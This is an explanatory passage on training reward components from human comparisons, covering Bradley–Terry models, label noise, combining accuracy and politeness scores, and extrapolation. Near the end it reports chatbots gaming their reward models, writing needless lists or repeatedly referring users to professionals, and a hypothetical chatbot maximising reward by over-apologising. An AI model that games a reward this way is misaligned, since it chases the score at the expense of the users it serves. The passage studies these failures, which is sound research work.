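A trace orders single states, so it can't teach a property that appears only over time, such as how softly a robot walks. Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, order whole clips of behaviour instead. A clip's score for an attribute α is the sum of a network's outputs over its states:

score(clip, α) = Σ f(state, α)

Training again uses the Bradley–Terry form, with these scores as the latent values. The same network can learn several attributes because α is an input.

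Adding up the scores of a clip's states can give a longer clip a higher total even when it is no softer than a shorter one. If every state scores 0.1, a clip of 50 states scores 5 and an equally soft clip of 100 states scores 10. The network can learn to correct for this only if the ordered examples include clips of different lengths.

A second network turns these scores into a reward for being close to a target level of the attribute, rather than for having as much of it as possible. A user who watches the robot walk can ask for softer movement or larger steps, and the system adjusts the target. The same design could suit politeness, since a customer who wants ordinary courtesy wouldn't want reply E, which apologizes too much.

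Guan and colleagues tested nine attributes in four simulated tasks and found that about 200 labelled clips were enough to learn two attributes at once. In 20 trials per task, the method reached the requested behaviour 17 to 20 times, after an average of about three or four rounds of feedback. A standard method that learns from overall preferences failed almost completely on one task and needed 85 to 162 comparisons on the others. The feedback counts for Guan's method exclude the 200 labelled clips, but later users can reuse those labels.

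These tests used no human annotators. The researchers generated the clips with a program and used measurable stand-ins for the attributes. "Softness", for example, depended on how fast the robot's feet moved and landed. The results show that a network can recover an order from clean labels, but not whether people would order the clips by softness in the same way.

The learned scores followed these stand-ins closely, even for extreme behaviour such as very soft steps. But the robot often failed to produce such behaviour on request, which Guan and colleagues attribute mainly to the second network. Training on a concept's score can therefore fail even when the score is accurate.

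### Yes-or-no labels with deliberate errors

In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021), Bobu, Paxton and colleagues varied the error rate directly. They taught a robot nine spatial concepts, such as "near", "above" and "upright", from yes-or-no labels. They first trained a small network on each concept, using the exact positions and sizes of objects in a simulator. They then used this network to label 80,000 more scenes, and trained a larger network on those scenes to work from the robot's camera data.

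A program simulated the person, and the researchers flipped between 0% and 50% of its answers. The small network tolerated error rates of about 1% to 10% but was much less accurate at 25%.

These figures don't carry over directly to comparisons, because the yes/no labels were imbalanced. For most of the concepts, randomly generated scenes included only about 8 positive examples for every 100 negative ones. If 10% of the labels are flipped, 10 negatives become false positives and only about 7 true positives remain, so most "yes" labels are wrong. Comparisons avoid this imbalance if the developer randomises which example comes first.

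The noise test also covered only the small network. That network labels the 80,000 scenes used to train the larger network, so the larger network would learn any mistakes in those labels. The researchers caution that random flips may be a poor model of how people make mistakes.

### What random errors do to an order

Suppose attentive annotators would pick D over C with probability P, and a fraction e of all answers is then flipped at random. The observed probability is

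P′ = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

This is the earlier formula for inattention with λ = 2e, so flipping 10% of answers has the same effect as random clicking on 20% of trials. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

P′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(P − ½)

As long as e is below one half, the reply that would have won most of the comparisons still does. But its lead shrinks, and so does the distance that a Bradley–Terry model infers from it. With 10% of answers flipped:

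| True win rate | Observed win rate | True distance | Fitted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 70% | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 99% | 89% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

When 10% of answers are flipped, large gaps between scores shrink most, because no reply can win more than 90% of the time. This can reverse the order of two replies that nobody compared directly. Suppose replies K, L, M and N have true politeness scores of 0, 1.9, 3.8 and 4.0, and annotators compare K with L, L with M, and K with N. Each gap of 1.9 shrinks to 1.36, which puts M at 2.72. The gap of 4.0 between K and N shrinks to 2.05, which puts N at 2.05. The model then ranks M above N, and collecting more of the same comparisons won't fix it. The developer could add the error rate to the model or have annotators compare M and N directly.

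Random errors also increase the number of judgments needed to reach the same certainty. For close pairs, the number grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the random error rate. That factor is 1.6 when e is 10%, 6 when it is 30%, and 25 when it is 40%.

Labels for single attributes may well contain this much noise. *Poolwise* (2026) estimates how reliable one annotator's ratings are in the HelpSteer2 data. From those estimates, the last column below gives the chance that one annotator would order two random responses the same way a large group of annotators would, assuming that ratings and errors follow bell curves.

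| Attribute | Reliability of one annotator | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.63 | 79% |
| Helpfulness | 0.62 | 79% |
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 73% |
| Complexity | 0.31 | 69% |
| Coherence | 0.26 | 67% |

A reward component for coherence would therefore be trained on labels with about a third of pairs in the wrong order, partly because the responses differed little in coherence.

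### Errors that depend on content

An error rate of a third isn't necessarily harmful. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) generated 300,000 comparisons from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless answer. The trend it had found with perfect labels still held, with a slightly looser fit. Bradley–Terry errors fall mostly on close pairs, and the better example in any pair is still more likely to win.

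Human errors also seem to concentrate on hard cases. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that annotators disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Close pairs therefore need more judgments to order, but the errors don't reverse their order unless they also favour one side.

Suppose 60% of attentive judgments favour a short, courteous reply over a long, blunt one. Some annotators are swayed by the useful details in the long reply. If a fraction a of the choices for the short reply switch to the long one, and a fraction b switch the other way, the short reply wins with probability

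P′ = (1 − a)P + b(1 − P)

When a is 30% and b is zero, the short reply's win rate falls from 60% to 42%, so it now ranks below the other reply, even though only 18% of the labels have changed. If the same share of labels had changed at random, the short reply would still win 56% of the time.

Much smaller biases can matter if they recur. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a bias that raises the probability of preferring one kind of reply from 0.50 to 0.53, which gives that kind an advantage of 0.12 on the Bradley–Terry scale. They argue that a reward model will learn this bias if it affects a whole class of prompts.

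The simulated annotators in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) make another error of this kind by judging a clip mainly by how it ends. Step t in a clip of L steps gets the weight γ^(L − t), where γ is below 1. Suppose the robot moves softly for the first 40 steps of one 50-step clip, and only for the last 10 steps of another. If γ is 0.9, the weights of the soft steps add up to 3.4 in the first clip and 6.5 in the second. Every annotator with this habit would call the second clip softer, although the robot moves softly for only a quarter as long in it.

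A component can also learn the wrong thing from correct ratings. *Poolwise* found that 64% of the variation in HelpSteer2's complexity ratings is between prompts, compared with 2% for helpfulness. A model could therefore predict complexity quite well by recognising demanding prompts, without being able to tell which of two replies to the same prompt is more complex. Recognising demanding prompts doesn't help train a chatbot, which can change its reply but not the prompt. Having annotators compare replies to the same prompt avoids this problem.

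### Experiments that vary the noise

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how label errors affect reward models, using a public set of about 160,000 human comparisons. The comparisons record which reply people judged better overall, so they bear only indirectly on single concepts. Wu randomly flipped between 10% and 50% of the labels and trained two reward models on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

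Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of the better and worse replies shrank much faster, halving when 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The formula above predicts a similar drop. Flipping 25% of labels halves the distance between close replies, and flipping 19% halves it for a pair with a 90% win rate. A developer who checks only accuracy would miss most of this change.

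Random label errors also made the smaller model's scores track reply length more closely. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. This may be because simple cues like length are easier to learn from noisy data than subtle ones.

Wu then chose which 30% of the labels to flip based on the score gap within each pair. Flipping the pairs with the largest gaps left most of the signal intact, but flipping those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. The smaller model disagreed with the original model on 40% of test pairs after the small-gap flips, compared with 23% after the large-gap flips and 20% after random flips.

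Wu suggests that close pairs provide most of what a reward model learns. This is hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry loss, in which a reversed clear pair shifts the scores more than a reversed close pair. Until someone replicates the result, it is safer to conclude that it matters which pairs contain the errors than that errors on close pairs are always the worst.

Showing annotators their own answers again may not catch reversed labels. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people picked the better of two replies and then explained some of their choices. For four of these choices, the page showed each person the reply they had rejected as if they had picked it. They objected in only 18 of 200 cases. The switch came after they had chosen, so the original choices may still have been sound.

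*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) tests single concepts more directly, though it trained image classifiers rather than reward models. The labels describe visible features of birds, and labellers had rated their confidence in each label from 1 to 4. The researchers corrupted 10% of the labels at the highest confidence, 20% at the next level, and so on. With standard training, the model scored an image with the feature higher than one without it 87.6% of the time, and a preference-based loss function did better.

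Even at the lowest confidence, this procedure would corrupt only 40% of labels, leaving most labels correct. It simulates unsure people, but not people who consistently judge a different concept. A more direct test for politeness would train two models on the same human orderings, one with 20% of the pairs reversed at random and the other with the same number reversed to favour the longer reply.

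## What an ordering leaves undetermined when components are combined

Suppose people have ordered a set of replies perfectly, once by accuracy and once by politeness. A developer trains a component on each order and adds the two scores. Reply X scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.2 on politeness, and reply Y scores 0.6 on both, so Y ranks higher, by 1.2 to 1.1. Squaring every accuracy score leaves the accuracy order unchanged, but X now ranks higher, by 1.01 to 0.96.

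Squaring these scores is a *monotone transformation*, which keeps their order but may change every distance between them. The original and squared scores both fit every comparison of accuracy, so more of these comparisons can't show which scores are right.

### When the order is enough

The order of two replies on each component determines which has the higher total only if one reply scores at least as high as the other on every component. With four unrelated components, this is true of one in eight random pairs. For any other pair, either reply can have the higher total, depending on which monotone transformation is applied to each component's scores.

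Adjusting the weights doesn't solve this, because a weight can correct for a change in a scale's units but not for a nonlinear change such as squaring. In a second pair, reply S scores 0.4 on accuracy and 0.2 on politeness, and reply T scores 0.1 and 0.6. S leads T by 0.3 on accuracy and trails by 0.4 on politeness, just as X does against Y, so with the original scores, any weights that favor X over Y also favor S over T, and vice versa. After the accuracy scores are squared, X leads by 0.45 on accuracy but S leads by only 0.15. With a politeness weight of 1, any accuracy weight between 0.89 and 2.67 now ranks X above Y but T above S.

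The problem is smaller with a single reward. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model needs to be right only up to a monotone transformation, since it is used to identify the better reply. This holds when a system generates several replies and keeps the highest-scoring one.

The usual way to train a chatbot maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, so the result depends on the size of the differences in reward as well as their order. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two replies that beat a reference reply 99% and 99.9% of the time. With Bradley–Terry scores as the reward and a penalty weight of 1, training makes the second reply about ten times more likely relative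 to the first than it was before. People would hardly notice the difference between the two if the reference reply was already good.

### Where the distances come from

The distances between a trained component's scores come partly from the assumed shape of the noise, which is logistic in Bradley–Terry and normal in Thurstone's model. *Взаимосвязи Закона сравнительных суждений Терстоуна и некоторых других моделей одномерного шкалирования* (Маничев, Федоров and Быков, 2018), a Russian review of scaling models, reports that the two curves never differ by more than one percentage point once the logistic scale is stretched by 1.7. In those units, a 75% win rate means a distance of 0.67 under Thurstone and 0.65 under Bradley–Terry. But a 99.9% win rate means 3.1 under Thurstone and 4.1 under Bradley–Terry. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes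 a family of models that differ in this curve, including a recent one that doesn't assume a particular shape.

Both models also measure distance in units of the noise, so the unit changes whenever the noise does. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, report that when people identify which of several stimuli they are perceiving, the estimated noise is about three times as large with seven stimuli as with two.

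Unequal noise between components changes how much each one counts in their sum. Suppose annotators pick the more accurate of two replies 95% of the time and the more polite one 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry distance is then 2.94 for accuracy and 0.85 for politeness, so in an unweighted sum the difference in accuracy counts 3.5 times as much. Nobody has said that accuracy matters more, and people may just find it easier to judge. If careless annotators then flip a tenth of the accuracy labels, the distance for accuracy falls to 1.82, which reduces its influence on the sum by more than a third.

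Perfect annotators would make the problem worse, because unanimous comparisons push Bradley–Terry scores apart without limit. The distances between scores then depend on whatever keeps them finite, such as a penalty on their size. Suppose five replies have a clear order and all ten comparisons are unanimous. If the loss includes 0.1 times the sum of the squared scores, the best-fitting scores are about −2.1, −1, 0, 1 and 2.1. They are almost evenly spaced, and they would be the same even if the top four replies were nearly identical and the fifth was an insult. With a tenth of the penalty, the scores run from −4.6 to 4.6, which more than doubles the component's influence on a sum of components.

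A reply's score also depends on the choice of examples. Pukdee and colleagues show that when one program writes polite replies, another writes rude ones, and the polite replies always win, a reply's score is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the polite program writes it to how often the rude program does. A reply that makes up 20% of the polite program's output and 1% of the rude program's scores ln 20, or 3.0. If it made up 5% of the rude program's output instead, it would score ln 4, or 1.4, even though people's opinion of it hadn't changed.

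For feature traces, the scale of the learned feature depends heavily on the endpoints, because training pushes all starting states to one value and all final states to another. Suppose the developer scales closeness to a laptop from 0 to 1. If one person stops each trace 30 cm from the laptop and another stops a metre away, the first person's feature is on average more than three times as steep. The robot would then treat each centimetre near the laptop as more important for the first person, even though that person is less worried about the laptop.

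Scaling scores to a fixed range is also sensitive to extremes. If politeness scores in the training data run from −2 to 2, a gap of 1 becomes 0.25 after scaling. Adding a single abusive reply with a score of −6 halves that to 0.125. The distances between the judged examples depend on the network's design and training, and networks usually learn smooth functions more easily than sudden steps.

Comparisons between replies to the same prompt also don't determine the overall level of the scores. Wang and colleagues point out that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt changes none of the predicted choices. If the developer simply adds the components' scores together, the constant doesn't affect how replies to that prompt compare. But if the developer squares the scores or applies any other nonlinear function, the results depend on the constant.

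### Getting a common unit from trade-offs

To add accuracy and politeness, the developer has to know how much politeness makes up for a given loss of accuracy. Judgments on one attribute at a time don't contain that information, so someone has to judge both together.

Suppose a customer wants a list of branch opening times. They find a courteous reply with six errors exactly as good as a curt reply with four, and a courteous reply with four errors exactly as good as a curt reply with three. In both cases the reduction in errors makes up for the same loss of courtesy, so going from six errors to four is worth as much as going from four to three. These two steps are equal units of value, obtained without asking the customer for numerical scores.

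This is the idea behind *additive conjoint measurement*. The economist Gérard Debreu published a version in 1960, and Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey independently developed another in *Simultaneous conjoint measurement* (1964). Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, explain why it was important. Physicists had long built scales by combining objects, such as by putting two weights in the same pan. In 1940, a committee of British scientists declared that psychology could have no fundamental measurement because it had no such operation. Conjoint measurement needs only an order over combinations of two attributes.

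If that order meets certain conditions, there is a scale f for accuracy and a scale g for politeness such that one reply is at least as good as another exactly when its f + g is at least as high. Each scale has its own arbitrary zero, but the two share a unit, so doubling f requires doubling g. Separate orders for accuracy and politeness can't determine this shared unit.

One condition is *independence*. If the more accurate of two equally polite replies is better, it has to stay better at every other level of politeness, and the same applies with the attributes swapped. Independence alone isn't enough, as this invented ranking of nine replies shows (higher numbers are better, and equal numbers mean that the person is indifferent):

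| | Low politeness | Medium politeness | High politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium accuracy | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| High accuracy | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The numbers rise along every row and column, so independence holds. If the ranking came from adding an accuracy score to a politeness score, the two 2s would mean that going from low to medium adds the same amount on either scale, and the two 6s would mean the same for going from medium to high. High accuracy with low politeness would then have to equal low accuracy with high politeness. But this person ranks the first at 4 and the second at 3, so no pair of scales can be added to reproduce the ranking.

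This ranking breaks the *cancellation* condition, also called the Thomsen condition. It requires that if (a, z) is as good as (c, y), and (c, x) is as good as (b, z), then (a, x) is as good as (b, y). This follows from adding the equations f(a) + g(z) = f(c) + g(y) and f(c) + g(x) = f(b) + g(z), because f(c) and g(z) cancel. Luce and Suppes note that with three or more attributes, a suitably extended form of independence implies cancellation. A developer with four components could therefore check whether the trade-off between any two stays the same when the others change.

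The remaining conditions, which rule out gaps and infinite differences, could fail for a component such as safety. If a person thinks no amount of courtesy makes up for even slightly dangerous advice, any finite weight on safety relative to courtesy misrepresents their view.

Researchers used this method to build scales of loudness in the 1970s. Applying it to chatbot replies would be harder. The theory doesn't account for noise, and an annotator who hesitates between two replies may not be exactly indifferent. It is also hard to change a reply's politeness without changing anything else. And with a small set of replies, the annotator's judgments may fit a range of scales, a problem that *Unique finite conjoint measurement* examines. A strict preference for X over Y shows only that X's lead on accuracy is worth more than Y's lead on politeness, whereas indifference shows that the two are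 equal.

### Fitting weights to overall preferences

A more practical method is to ask which of two replies is better overall and find the weights that best predict the answers:

P(X over Y) = σ(w₁ · difference in accuracy + w₂ · difference in politeness)

Here σ is the Bradley–Terry curve. Noise in the overall judgments shrinks both weights by about the same factor, so their ratio is more reliable than the relative scale of two separately trained components. The weights also adjust to each component's unit.

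Weights alone can't correct a nonlinear scale, as the example with X, Y, S and T shows. To correct one, the developer has to fit a curve as well as a weight for each component, using overall comparisons at many levels of both attributes. The attributes also have to vary separately enough across the replies. If the accurate replies are nearly always the polite ones, many combinations of weights predict the overall comparisons equally well. Correctness and helpfulness correlated at 0.94 in the HelpSteer2 ratings, so separate weights for those two would mean little.

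This method still requires the overall judgments that separate components were supposed to replace, though fewer of them. Those judgments have the same problems as before, such as cycles and disagreement about priorities.

### Transforming scores before adding them

Wang and colleagues avoid asking for trade-offs by redefining the goal. They want a reply that is good on every attribute, and they call a reply "good" on an attribute if people would prefer it to a chosen reference reply. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability of that is σ(r − r_ref), where r is the reply's score and r_ref is the reference's. The reward is the sum of the logarithms:

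u = log σ(r₁ − r₁_ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂_ref)

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the two judgments are independent, u is the logarithm of the probability that the reply is good on both attributes.

Wang and colleagues compare two replies on two attributes, each with its own reference. The first reply beats the reference 90% of the time on each attribute, and the second does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The raw scores of each reply add up to 4.39, so the two replies tie under a plain sum. But the probability of being good on both attributes is 81% for the first reply and 45% for the second.

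The halo effect breaks the independence assumption, but it wouldn't change the order in this example. However the two attributes depend on each other, the first reply is good on both at least 80% of the time and the second at most 45%. If the replies were closer, the halo effect could change their order.

The trade-off also remains, and it now depends on the references. If the reference for politeness is low, most replies already count as polite, so training concentrates on the other attribute. For harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they used an estimate of the score that 85% of the original chatbot's replies would fall below. When they combined the two attributes, they chose other references, partly to match the weights that had worked best for the plain sum.

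They trained the two reward models on human comparisons and used them to train a small chatbot. They counted a reply as a success if it beat the original chatbot's median on both attributes. The transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores, both when they trained the chatbot and when they just picked the best of up to 191 replies.

However, the judges were AI models, not people. The main judge for the combined goal was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it could share any bias in those comparisons. The results are better evidence that the method produces balanced scores than that people would prefer the replies.

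The reference reply was also essential. When Wang and colleagues applied the logarithmic curve with a fixed reference of zero instead, the chatbot did worse than with raw scores. A reward model can add a different constant to its scores for each prompt, so a score of zero has no fixed meaning.

### When context changes how much a feature matters

A sum also assumes that a given difference on a component matters equally in every situation. For a robot in a kitchen, distance from the stove matters when the stove is hot but not when it is off. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) handles this by transforming the feature before adding it. The resulting *calibrated feature* takes the distance and the rest of the robot's state and returns a value between 0 and 1. With the stove off, every distance should get the same value. The reward is then a weighted sum of calibrated features,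 with weights fitted to overall preferences.

A person teaches such a feature by comparing two states and saying in which one the robot respects it better, or that there is no difference. If the stove is off in both, the right answer is "no difference", however far away the robot is. The person has to judge how much the distance matters, not just which distance is greater, so the answers can't be checked by measuring distance.

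The largest reported gains come from tests in which a program simulated the users' answers. The method needed a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy, and it was up to 15% more accurate when only five to ten overall comparisons were available. The researchers defined the true rewards in these tests as weighted sums of calibrated features, the form the method assumes. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features instead of one.

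The twelve-person study of distances from a person and a stove tested the same method. Participants rated the calibrated features as closer to what they wanted than the original ones, with little further improvement between 50 and 100 answers. But they judged each feature separately, so the study doesn't show that the features combine into a good reward. Six participants wanted roughly the same relationship between a utensil's sharpness and its distance from a person, and the other six wanted five different variations.

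### More of an attribute isn't always better

Reply E, with its thousand apologies, may be the most polite of the parcel replies but not the one customers want. The psychologist Clyde Coombs developed a model for such cases, called *unfolding*, in which each person has an ideal point on the scale and prefers whichever item is closer to it. Маничев and colleagues give the resulting rule that a person prefers the lower of two items exactly when that person's ideal point lies below the midpoint between the items.

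Suppose replies C, D and E have politeness values of 1, 2 and 5. Everyone agrees on this order, but people prefer different replies:

| Ideal politeness | Preference, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | C, D, E |
| 1.5 to 3 | D, C, E |
| 3 to 3.5 | D, E, C |
| Above 3.5 | E, D, C |

Nobody ranks D last, because it falls between the other two replies in politeness. When people disagree about the best reply, a developer can look for this pattern to tell whether they still share one scale of politeness.

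Annotators asked only to compare politeness may still judge by how much politeness they prefer. Someone who finds E too polite may call it less polite than D, and the component then learns a mixture of politeness and approval.

A reward that peaks at a target level, like the one Guan and colleagues used for robot movement, avoids rewarding excess, but it makes even a single component depend on distances. If the target is 3.3, D is closer to it than E is (1.3 against 1.7). Taking the logarithm of all the values keeps their order but makes E closer (0.42 against 0.50).

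Preferences can supply some of the missing information about distances. Suppose B, C, D and E are in order of increasing politeness, and someone prefers E to B but C to D. Their ideal level of politeness must be above the midpoint of B and E and below the midpoint of C and D, so the gap between B and C must be larger than the gap between D and E. This inference doesn't use noise, but it assumes that being above the ideal is as bad as being below it by the same amount.

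### Beyond the examples people have judged

Training favours the behaviour with the highest score, which is often unlike anything that people have ordered. Suppose annotators have compared replies with no apology, one apology and two, and have always judged the reply with more apologies more polite. A network might learn to score a reply with n apologies as n or as n − n²/6. Both functions order the three kinds of reply correctly, but they give a reply with twenty apologies scores of 20 and about −47. If the reward adds the first score to an accuracy score between 0 and 1, the chatbot can gain far more by apologising than by being right.

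The range of examples also limits what a reward model can learn from comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if all the rejected replies are obviously bad, the model may learn crude cues such as format and miss subtle differences in truthfulness. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found that even within the range, randomly chosen comparisons didn't always cover important situations, and some learned features still varied with distance when the stove was off.

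Wang and colleagues found that when they trained a chatbot on the plain sum of raw scores, its success on the combined goal fell as it moved further from its starting point. Chatbots trained on raw scores for a single attribute picked up habits that the reward models scored highly. The one trained for helpfulness wrote more lists, and the one trained for harmlessness repeatedly told users to see a doctor, therapist or lawyer.

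These habits were much less common with the transformed rewards, which limit what a chatbot can gain from very high scores. A reply that scores the same as the reference gets log 0.5, or −0.69, and no reply can get more than 0, so each component can add at most 0.69 above the reference. A reply that scores 5 points below the reference gets 4.3 less than the reference does. Training therefore concentrates on poor replies, whose scores are more likely to lie within the range that people have judged.

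A limit of this kind doesn't correct a wrong score. If the reward model mistakes a reply with twenty apologies for an excellent one, the reply still counts as good. To correct the score, people have to judge such replies, which is one reason to collect new comparisons of replies from each version of a chatbot.
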